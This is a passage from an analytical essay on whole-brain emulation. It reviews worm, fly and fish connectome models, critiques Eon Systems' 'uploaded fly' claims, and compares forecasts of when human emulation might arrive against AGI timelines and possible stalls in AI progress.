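The argument counts against the view that a wiring diagram is sufficient. It counts less against emulation in general, because the 1986 map left out much of what an emulation needs, including how strongly each connection acts and whether it excites or inhibits. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites recordings showing that the worm's anatomy alone is a poor predictor of how activity spreads through its nervous system. One reason is that its neurons also signal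 to each other chemically outside the synapses. Better measurements might supply what is missing, but forty years with the complete diagram have not been enough to emulate the worm, which should lower confidence that the remaining work is routine.

A team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published BAAIWorm, one of the most complete attempts, in 2024. It models 136 of the 302 neurons with realistic branching shapes and places them in a simulated body that moves through a three-dimensional environment. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive target much as real worms do. But the team fitted the connection strengths to make the correlations between neurons' activity match those in recordings, and also had to fit the link from motor neurons to muscles. Brunton's warning applies especially to the fitted link between neurons and muscles. The model is not yet an emulation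 of a worm, because it omits more than half of the neurons and has no rules for lasting learning.

### What the fly brain model predicted

The fruit fly provides the best evidence so far that measured wiring can predict behaviour. Shiu and colleagues started from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female's brain, and modelled 127,400 neurons with the leaky integrate-and-fire equations. Each neuron i has a voltage vᵢ and an input gᵢ, which change as follows:

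dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

The voltage drifts towards its resting level of −52 millivolts, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, unless input pushes it up. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When a neuron's voltage reaches −45 millivolts, it fires and resets, and 1.8 milliseconds later the input to every neuron downstream jumps. The size of the jump depends on how many synapses join the two cells. Its sign depends on which neurotransmitter the first cell probably releases, which software predicted from the microscope images. Nearly all the other numbers came from earlier experiments and models. The only free parameter for the whole brain was the effect of a single synapse, which left almost no room to tune the model towards the right answers.

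They then switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar. A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. MN9 fired in every run with the correct wiring. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100, a difference that few brain models have shown so clearly.

The model also made some non-obvious predictions. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracted flies to food with a little salt in it. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly eating very sweet food. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate the neurons in living flies and found both effects. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The diagram suggests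 that both groups would activate the cell, but the model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and recordings confirmed this.

These are real successes, but press coverage reduced them to a misleading number. When Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, publicised the model in 2026, its cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that it had predicted motor behaviour at 95% accuracy, in an announcement that Human Progress reprinted. Futurism repeated the figure. The 2024 paper says only "greater than 90%", and the 95% almost certainly comes from one experiment in it. The team activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in living flies, and recorded whether the proboscis moved:

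| | Real flies extended the proboscis | Real flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of 106 neuron types, or 95%. Predicting "no extension" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%, because most of the types don't move the proboscis. The more telling result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do, with only one false alarm. Stimulating the simulated neurons at 200 firings a second instead of 50 added five more false alarms.

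Shiu and colleagues report that the model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions they could check, and on 84% when they excluded the 106-type experiment because it was so lopsided. The 84% figure is the fairest summary of the model's accuracy, and it's still impressive for a model with one free parameter.

The test covered very little of the brain, however. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400 simulated neurons, less than 0.4%. The team tested feeding and antennal grooming, in which a few steps lead from a known sensation to a known movement, and chose them partly because decades of experiments had identified the sensory and motor neurons involved. The team did not test navigation, courtship or memory.

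The model's errors reflected its simplifications. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory neuron does nothing, whereas in a living brain it would quieten cells that were already active. The model also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which flies need to start feeding. When the team disabled a gene for processing neuropeptides (slow chemical messengers) in those cells, flies behaved much as if the cells had been silenced, so Usnea probably works through signals that the model leaves out. The model also omits the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, internal states such as hunger, and learning.

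### Eon's virtual fly

In early March 2026, Wissner-Gross released a video of a virtual fly walking around a sandpit, stopping to clean itself and eating banana, beside a display of brain activity. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then posted on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Shiu had joined the company by then, and the virtual fly ran on his team's model.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it worked. The engineers combined the brain model with a separate model of the fly's visual system and with NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints that other researchers had built. Every 15 milliseconds the system went through the same loop:

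1. Events in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae or sugar on a leg, activated the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculated how activity spread.
3. Software read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and turned it into instructions such as "go forward", "turn" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body carried out the instructions, which changed what the fly sensed next.

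The walking came from the controllers in the fourth step, which had learned their movements by imitating real flies. The brain model did not coordinate the legs. Eon used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain, and its engineers manually set how strongly each one affected speed or turning. They called the simulated vision "decorative" because it barely influenced the simulated fly's behavior.

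According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could have replaced the connectome and produced much the same video. This is a fair objection to the video as evidence, but it doesn't show that the brain model contributed nothing. The link from sugar to feeding passed the shuffling test in 2024, so the wiring probably determined when the virtual fly ate. Eon could settle this by repeating the demonstration with shuffled wiring.

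Outsiders can't easily check Eon's emulation. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published code for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not for the connection between brain and body, the only new part. Accounts also differ on how Eon built that connection. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, while Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and mappings set by hand.

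The model represents neurotransmitters and connection strengths crudely, as predicted transmitter types and synapse counts. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University therefore went too far when he told The Verge, in an article that TechYes carried, that it lacked both. He was right that these predictions and counts don't measure how a synapse behaves. M2now's *Flies In The Machine* claimed that the virtual fly has "91% behavior accuracy". The obvious source is the 91% in the 2024 paper, which describes predictions about single neurons in a model that had no body.

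Andregg defended the word "upload" by saying that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, the 2024 model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, and so is any simulation built on real anatomy. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Several of the sharpest critics want brain emulation to succeed, so their objections are hard to attribute to hostility.

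### The male fly's nervous system, and Doom

One gap in Eon's fly was the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands from the brain into coordinated movement. In September 2026 a team led by the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published in *Cell* the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord. The map took a decade to make and contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map yet by number of neurons. A map of a female's brain and nerve cord also came out recently, so researchers can start to measure how much two flies differ.

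Modellers could now try to control the legs with a model of the fly's own nerve cord instead of a ready-made walking routine. That would be a much harder test than Eon's, because errors in the brain model would show up as stumbling.

Most of the early attention went to programmers who, within weeks, had connected versions of the fly's brain to Minecraft, fighting games and trading bots, as *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) recounts. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that the fly's brain could play Doom and Super Mario 64. No neuron in a fly corresponds to a button on a game controller, so a programmer has to decide, or train software to decide, which neurons control which button and how the picture on the screen enters the brain. As with the worm that walked on a fly's legs, the skill may lie entirely in that added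 layer. A game score would be evidence about the connectome only if a random network of the same size, connected to the game in the same way, did clearly worse. Pinheiro, though an enthusiast, says that none of this is mind uploading.

### Fish, and the first evidence on learning

Work on fish has drawn less attention but bears more directly on the steps missing from the fly models. Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record activity across a live fish's whole brain and map the same brain's wiring afterwards. Google's connectomics team has released a preliminary dataset containing both the recording and the map for one fish. Modellers could use it for the test that Carboncopies proposes, by building a model from the wiring and checking it against that fish's recorded activity.

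In a *Nature* study led by Columbia University, researchers mapped a circuit in the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish that learns to predict sensory signals. They combined the map with other data to model how the circuit's connections change as it learns. Januszewski and Jain, whose team helped with the mapping, describe the result as the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. It covers one specialised circuit that physiologists already understood unusually well, but it suggests that researchers can work out update rules at least where they know what a circuit is for.

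### Mice, and the large brain projects

In March 2026 Eon said that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, by early 2028. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 560 times as many as the fly model. Wissner-Gross argued that after the fly, emulating a mouse brain was a question "of scale, not of kind". Eon was still gathering the data it would need around the time of the announcement, and no mouse emulation had been reported by early October 2026.

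The target looks unrealistic against estimates for the wiring map alone. Even Schons's optimistic plan would take about five years, and the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, cites an estimate of 10 to 15. By 2025 the largest single piece of mouse brain that researchers had mapped was only about a five-hundredth of the whole. The fly model's successes were also in short, largely innate reflexes, whereas a mouse depends far more on what it has learned. And biologists have no set of genetic tools comparable to the fly's for switching on a mouse's cell types one by one to check a whole-brain model.

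Two earlier projects show the risk of building large simulations before the necessary measurements exist. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. It aimed to simulate a rodent's brain in biological detail, and eventually a human's. Its best-known result, from 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons in a tiny piece of rat cortex. The team had measured samples of neurons and used statistical rules to generate the connections between them, so the model did not reproduce the wiring of any particular rat. The project ended in 2024 without a working simulation of a whole brain.

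Markram also drove the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 and whose most prominent goal was to simulate a human brain. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a protest letter in 2014, many because they thought the goal premature, and the organisers later replaced the leadership and narrowed the aims. The project ended in 2023 and cost roughly €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases, computing tools and a shared research platform called EBRAINS, all of which neuroscientists use, but it did not simulate a human brain.

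Neither of those two projects scanned a whole brain and copied it, so neither counts as a failed attempt at the procedure that Sandberg and Bostrom described. But they do undermine the idea that enough computing power and known equations will make up for missing data. Markram's forecasts of a simulated human brain within about a decade are also a reason to discount confident dates from people who are raising money for the work.

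### Which steps have worked in an animal

| Step | Best result so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and trace a whole nervous system | Worm and adult fly, up to 166,000 neurons | Still needs years of human checking; a human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons |
| Infer how neurons respond from structure | Fly feeding and grooming, 84% of predictions correct outside the lopsided experiment | Poor results in the worm; under 0.4% of the fly model was active in the main test |
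| Match activity across the whole brain | No demonstrated match; zebrafish data now allow a test | Recordings that cover most neurons, in larger animals |
| Reproduce lasting learning | One circuit in the elephantnose fish | No model of a whole brain does this |
| Carry over one individual's memories | None | Nobody has scanned a trained animal and found its training in the model |
| Control a body through the animal's own nervous system | Partial, in BAAIWorm | Fitted or ready-made links to the muscles |

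Scanning and tracing are the only steps that researchers have completed for a whole animal. The fly results support a limited form of Bostrom's claim that copying a brain can work without a theory of intelligence. Crude model neurons with the right wiring reproduced two reflexes without anyone programming them in. This makes it more likely that simplified models will be enough to simulate a brain's activity over time.

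Nobody has yet tested, even in a worm, whether an emulation of a whole brain can learn and retain what it learns, or whether it keeps the memories of the individual that was scanned. An emulated researcher would need to do both, and an experiment on a fly could test them together. Flies learn within minutes to avoid an odour that comes with an electric shock, so a team could train a fly, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation avoids the same odour and can learn to avoid another. Until such an experiment gives a clear result, faster microscopes will bring forward the date of a human connectome more than that of a human emulation.

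## Forecasting when emulation could arrive

An emulation of a human brain can't arrive until the scan, the model and the computer it needs are all ready. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) gave each requirement a range of possible dates, drew one date at random from each range, and took the latest of the three as the arrival date. He repeated this 100,000 times to produce a spread of arrival dates from assumptions that anyone can inspect and change.

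### How Sandberg's model works

In each run, the arrival date is:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scan, T_neuroscience)

Six inputs determine the three dates:

| Input | What each run draws | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Level of biological detail | A level near detailed electrophysiology, with a variance of one level | Opinion at the 2007 Oxford workshop |
| Budget for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely | Sandberg's guess |
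| Computing power per dollar | An S-shaped curve fitted to a random sample of past prices | Data that Koh and Magee published in 2006 |
| Start of serious research on scanning | A date within 30 years of 2014 (presumably with each year equally likely) | Sandberg's guess |
| Delay from that start to a successful scan | A normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, with negative values made positive | Comparison with the project to sequence the human genome |
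| Delay from the same start to sufficient neuroscience | A broader distribution, with a standard deviation of 30 years | Sandberg's guess |

The level of detail determines how much computing power an emulation needs. Sandberg took the levels from the 2008 report he wrote with Bostrom. Emulating a whole human brain with simple model neurons takes about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Detailed electrophysiology, which tracks ion channels and currents in small compartments of each cell, takes 10²². Adding the cell's metabolism raises this to 10²⁵.

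Suppose a run needs C operations per second and has a budget of B dollars. The hardware date is the first year t in which M(t) × B ≥ C, where M(t) is the computing power that one dollar buys. To generate M(t), Sandberg repeatedly sampled the historical data at random, with replacement, and fitted a curve to each sample. Nearly all the curves flatten by 2100, because he expected physical limits to slow progress eventually. If a curve flattens too low for M(t) × B to reach C, that run never produces an emulation.

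By 2100 the middle 90% of the curves run from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions a second per dollar. The top figure is absurd, because Sandberg cites a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram for a computer that stores bits in single atoms, and a dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of such a machine. This probably has little effect on the forecast, since in a run with unlimited computing power the arrival date depends only on scanning or neuroscience.

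In Sandberg's forecast, the scanning and neuroscience work both begin when exploratory scans of small samples give way to industrial projects aimed at whole brains. He considered scanning an engineering job that would take about a decade. He found neuroscience the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can pick a comparable past project until researchers know what kind of problem they face. He also assumed that the problem can be solved, so his dates don't apply if scans cannot capture what matters or if brains are not computable.

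### What the model produces

Assuming emulation eventually arrives, version 1.2 of the paper gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080, with 2.4% before 2040. In 20% of the model's runs, computing never becomes cheap enough. Including those runs lowers the chances by the same three dates to 20%, 40% and 60%, and moves the median from 2064 to around 2070.

Among the successful runs, hardware arrives last in 56%, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The order affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, people will already have seen the method work in emulations of small animals. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent stagnation, and there might already be enough computing power to run many copies.

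The dates depend heavily on how Sandberg projected computing power:

| Data and curve | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Runs that never get enough hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's 2001 data, S-shaped curve (versions 1.0 and 1.1) | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Koh and Magee's 2006 data, S-shaped curve (version 1.2) | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| Exponential curve (appendix to version 1.2) | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None, since the curve has no ceiling |

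The older data give a more pessimistic forecast overall, even though their median of 2059 is earlier than the newer median of 2064. Half the runs in the older data fail, so the chance of emulation by 2074 is only about 37%, compared with roughly 50% in the newer data.

Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, objected to its ceiling on computing power. He was responding to the version with the older data, in which computing costs approach a permanent floor by about 2040. He accepted that progress could slow, but thought it very implausible that costs would soon permanently stop falling while artificial computers were still far more expensive than brains, which themselves seem far from optimal. To him, the fixed budget also seemed to imply that economic growth would end.

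The exponential version partly answers Hanson's objection. Sandberg dropped the ceiling in this version because a rich enough civilisation might be able to afford vast amounts of computing. But his exponential curves follow the slow long-term trend and miss the faster progress after 2000, so the median moves half a century later. The budget also stays fixed, though letting it grow would hardly change the median. Growth of 2% a year multiplies a budget by only 2.7 in 50 years, and falling computer prices could add as much computing power in about three. Over several centuries, however, budget growth would turn many of the "never" runs into late successes. Hanson's objection is therefore a good reason to ignore the 20%, but a weak reason to expect emulation much sooner.

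Sandberg advised taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses. One of the paper's figures also looks wrong. He says that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS (millions of instructions a second), which he equates with modelling the brain's proteins. That is 10³³ instructions a second, whereas the 2008 report gives 10²⁶ operations a second for that level. He may have written "MIPS" by mistake, since 10²⁷ instructions a second would be only ten times the report's figure. If the program itself confused the units, it set the computing requirement a million times too high, and its hardware dates are decades too late.

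### One run by hand

Suppose a run draws detailed electrophysiology, which needs 10²² operations a second, and a budget of $100 million. Each dollar must then buy 10¹⁴ operations a second. This example replaces the fitted curve with a simple trend from the slower of the 2008 report's two projections, in which a dollar buys 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2068 and computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years. The run needs only a hundredth of the 2068 figure, so its hardware arrives two tenfold steps, or about 13 years, earlier, in 2055.

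If serious research starts in 2024, scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience takes 35, then the scan is ready in 2036 and the neuroscience in 2059. Emulation needs both, so it arrives in 2059.

Finishing the scan ten years sooner or having a budget ten times larger would not by itself change the arrival date. Cutting the neuroscience delay to 15 years would bring emulation forward by only four years, to 2055, because the computers would not be ready sooner. With both the shorter delay and the larger budget, emulation would arrive in 2049.

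### What newer evidence changes

The estimated computing requirement has changed most. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a fairly detailed model that can learn would need up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, one ten-thousandth of the figure in the worked example. On the same trend and budget, the hardware date would move from 2055 to 2030. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 H100 chips, about 0.1% of the 18 million H100-equivalents it projected would exist worldwide by the end of 2025. Sandberg's assumption that emulations would have enough storage years before they had enough processing power now looks mistaken, but the memo's chip count already allows for the shortage of memory. Hardware would therefore rarely be the last requirement met, unless emulation turns out to require modelling the chemistry inside cells.

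Whether serious research has started depends on what counts. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. If this counts, research started earlier than the model's average start date of 2029. If only an industrial project aimed at a human brain counts, nobody has started yet, and ruling out start dates before late 2026 moves the average to about 2035.

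Ten years from there to a human scan looks optimistic, because a human brain has about 72,000 times the volume of the tissue that the American programme hopes to scan by 2028. The model also leaves out the cost of scanning, as Sandberg acknowledged, and scanning may cost far more than the computers. Better instruments could help. At the Foresight Institute workshop in 2023, Logan Collins of Washington University suggested that one beamline at a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays, could image an expanded human brain in about a year. His figures imply a resolution of about 75 nanometres in the original tissue, which is too coarse for the thinnest axons, and he acknowledged that finer images might take longer.

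In neuroscience, the fly model's successes favour earlier dates, but the update rules could still cause a very long delay. Sandberg suggested adding feedback between scanning and neuroscience, since each should speed up the other. This would also bring the dates forward.

Including more of the required steps would push forecasts later. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, warned that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation depends on and may therefore miss the slowest. Sandberg's three dates do not separately account for preserving the tissue or proofreading the wiring map. If three independent requirements each have an 80% chance of being ready by a given year, the chance that all of them will be is 51%. With six, it falls to 26%. Real requirements are not independent, so the drop is smaller, but adding requirements can never bring forward the date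 when all of them are ready.

The newer evidence moves the hardware date earlier and probably the scan date later. It also makes the model less useful as a forecast, because computing power was the only input based on a long series of measurements. Without hardware as a constraint, the arrival date depends almost entirely on guesses about when serious research will start and how long it will take.

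### Other published dates

In a 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, delaying human emulation until as late as about 2100.

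His cost estimate depends on prices falling much faster than they have so far. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome and recently cost about $100 in small animals, a tenfold drop roughly every 17 years. A human connectome for $30 billion would require about 35 cents a neuron. At the historical rate, the cost would fall from $100 to 35 cents in the mid-2060s. But proofreading alone costs $1,000 for a rodent neuron, and starting from that figure, the cost would not reach 35 cents until the early 2080s. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 a neuron by 2030, which would be a sharp break from the trend.

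Schons's dates are for a generic brain, because he expects researchers to combine data from many individuals. The first human emulation would therefore not have any particular person's memories and personality. It might also lack the learned connections that make someone a competent physicist, in which case it would need an education before it could do research. The 2026 memo adds that Schons seems to have in mind a model with fixed synapses, but this is doubtful because he lists activity-driven changes in wiring among the components that any viable emulation must include.

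Neuroscientists expect a longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them in 2024. Some were specialists in how brains store memories, and the rest came from the abstract lists of a computational neuroscience conference. Their median dates for emulation were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others responded, so the sample may not be representative. Respondents also gave a median probability of about 40% that an emulation could in theory be made from the structure of a preserved brain.

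The largest disagreement is over how long the step from mouse to human will take. The survey medians are 60 years apart, whereas Schons's optimistic dates are 10 to 20 years apart. He treats emulating a human brain largely as a bigger, more expensive version of emulating a mouse brain. The neuroscientists may expect new scientific problems at that scale, or they may doubt that anyone will pay for it. Small animals will provide a much earlier test. If nobody has a convincing emulation of a fly or a larval fish by 2034, Schons's later dates will look much too early.

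On the public forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) showed an estimate of November 2073 in October 2025, based on 173 forecasters. A related question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), shows the same estimate, with a range from January 2042 to 2207. This estimate is close to Sandberg's median when his failed runs are counted, but the range is too wide for the agreement to mean much.

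Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, assessed whether emulation could arrive by 2063. They considered the same three requirements as Sandberg, plus a simulated body and environment. They thought the outcome depended mostly on whether engineers could develop tiny probes to gather data inside living brains, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. These two uncertainties gave them four scenarios. They judged the most likely to be one in which emulation arrives and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. The most likely of four scenarios can still have a probability below one half, so this is weaker than a prediction that emulation will arrive by 2063. The probes have also lost favour. At the 2023 workshop, Dalrymple listed neural dust, a proposal for tiny implants that communicate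 by ultrasound, among the approaches he thought would not work.

The shortest forecasts come from people trying to make emulation happen. McIntyre told the same workshop that uploading a human might be possible within five years, and Dalrymple presented a plan designed to fit a ten-year timeline for AI. No complete mouse connectome existed by October 2026, so a human upload in 2028 is practically impossible. Hanson told the workshop only that an age of emulations could begin in the next century.

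| Forecast | Human emulation | Generic brain or particular person? | What it assumes about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIntyre, at the Foresight Institute workshop | Possible by 2028 | Particular person | Under $100 million for the scan |
| Schons, for Asimov Press | Late 2040s; could slip by 20–50 years | Generic | Tens of billions of dollars, possibly ten times more |
| Eth and colleagues | By 2063 in the most likely scenario | Particular person, with memories and skills intact | No fixed budget in the headline result |
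| Sandberg, version 1.2 | Median 2064 if it ever arrives | A scan of one brain | $1 million to $1 billion for computing; no limit on scanning |
| Metaculus | November 2073 | Not clear from the question's title | None stated in the title |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Median around 2125 | Probably a particular person, since the survey was about stored memories | Left to respondents |

### How funding affects the dates

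The 2026 memo estimates that funding specifically for emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year and that fewer than 500 people work on it. At $30 million a year, the field could pay for Schons's fly or fish project in a little over three years. The mouse project would take 33 years, and a $30 billion human emulation would take 1,000. Reaching the human target by 2048 would require an average of about $1.4 billion a year, nearly 50 times as much. Schons's dates are therefore best read as what an ambitious, well-funded programme might achieve.

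More money would speed up some steps much more than others. Scanning can be split among many machines, so a team that wants a scan in one month instead of a year can buy about 12 times as many microscopes and robots. In Sandberg's model, raising the computing budget from $1 million to $1 billion makes the hardware affordable about 19 years sooner on the slower price trend and 11 on the faster one, though this matters only when hardware is the last requirement to be met. Neuroscience gains less because each experiment depends on earlier results.

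According to the memo, a single investment of $1 billion would equal 10 to 50 years of current spending, but would bring emulation forward by fewer years than that. Its author thinks that spending on the scale of AI, at hundreds of billions of dollars, would shift the dates meaningfully, but does not expect anyone to spend that much before AGI arrives. Jacob Cannell gave one reason at the 2023 workshop, arguing that emulation must cost no more than AGI to be economically viable. As long as investors expect AGI soon, few will pay tens of billions for a slower route to the same kind of labour. A long stall in AGI research would give emulation more time and investors more reason to fund it, which could make it arrive sooner.

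## Judging whether AGI research would stall, and how

For emulation to arrive first, a stall has to last from the date AGI would otherwise have arrived until an emulation is ready. Forecasters disagree about both dates by decades, so the required stall could be anywhere from zero to most of a century.

### How many years a stall has to cover

In late July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus put the first general AI system at October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on earlier questions), reported a much later date in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert chose 2050 and its median superforecaster 2047. Taking 2032 as a fast forecast and 2050 as a slow one, the stall would have to last this long:

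| Forecast for human emulation | Stall needed if AGI is due in 2032 | Stall needed if AGI is due in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Schons's optimistic date, about 2048 | 16 years | None; emulation is two years ahead |
| Sandberg's median, 2064 | 32 years | 14 years |
| Metaculus, 2073 | 41 years | 23 years |
| Surveyed neuroscientists' median, 2125 | 93 years | 75 years |

These gaps are between central estimates, each of which has a wide spread. Schons's date also assumes far more funding than emulation research now receives.

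People often repeat the 2050 date without its two conditions. It assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Taken at face value, the two answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute also defined AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus forecasters, answering an easier question about "weakly general AI", expected it by August 2028.

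The slow forecast already includes some of the stalls that would help emulation. People who expect AGI in 2050 presumably think that something will get in the way, such as a missing idea or a shortage of money. Adding a separate probability of a stall to their forecast would count those stalls twice.

The table also assumes that a stall freezes AGI research completely. If chips and algorithms keep improving while a ban holds back large training runs, developers will have less left to do when the ban ends. AGI could then follow within a year or two, so the ban would have to last almost until the first emulation was running.

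### What the measurements show

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months in its earlier work (METR, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

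A horizon of 16 hours would have to double seven times to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. Counting from spring 2026, that would happen by mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, and by spring 2030 if it doubles every seven months.

This extrapolation starts at the limit of METR's measurements. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. METR also warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models for lack of capacity. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), based on the data available in early October, lists the last logged update as 8 May, so a slowdown that began in the summer would not show up. The older estimates are also imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4.9 hours, with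 a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. That range spans nearly two doublings, or about six months of progress at the January rate.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. The best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, with no sign of flattening. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, up from 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. But a benchmark stops measuring progress once models score near its maximum. On the hardest tier of Epoch's own mathematics test, the best score rose from about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 to 97.6% (on a corrected set of problems) in September 2026, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. An index built from such tests shows that models keep improving at what the tests measure, but not how much of a scientist's job the tests leave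 out.

Measurements up to September 2026 showed no stall. This is good evidence that a stall has not already begun, but weak evidence about the 2030s, because none of these trends covers even a decade at the current pace of investment.

### What forecasters and sceptics actually claim

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Such systems could speed up the remaining work, so people who accept these forecasts tend to expect AGI soon afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts much slower progress, but the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is a reason to give the 2050 date less weight, though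 benchmark scores have risen faster than practical usefulness before.

Sceptics of rapid progress make several different claims, few of which amount to predicting a stall of decades. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), but he is working on a different kind of system. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). He could be right about Astra even if AGI arrived two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Slower growth from a fast start might delay AGI by several years, well short of the 16 years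 that even Schons's dates require.

LeCun's view most strongly supports the case for emulation, because it implies that today's leading approach to AGI lacks something essential. But if he is right and his alternative works, AGI still comes first.

### Four kinds of stall

How well emulation would do in a stall depends on how much it keeps of its money, computer chips, machine-learning tools for tracing neurons and permission to proceed:

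| Cause of the stall | Funding | Chips | Machine-learning tools | Legal permission | Would emulation gain ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling stops paying | Small, but mostly independent of AI profits | Plentiful and probably cheaper | Kept | Unchanged | Yes, while the stall lasts |
| An essential insight is missing | Likely to grow | Plentiful | Kept and still improving | Unchanged | Yes, but brain research may also end the stall |
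| A moratorium | Depends on the law | Rationed or monitored | Current tools kept; more powerful ones restricted | Depends on how the law defines AI | Only if the law exempts emulation |
| A shock to computing and science | Cut | Scarce once existing chips wear out | Kept, with little improvement | Unchanged | Little, if at all |

### If scaling stops paying

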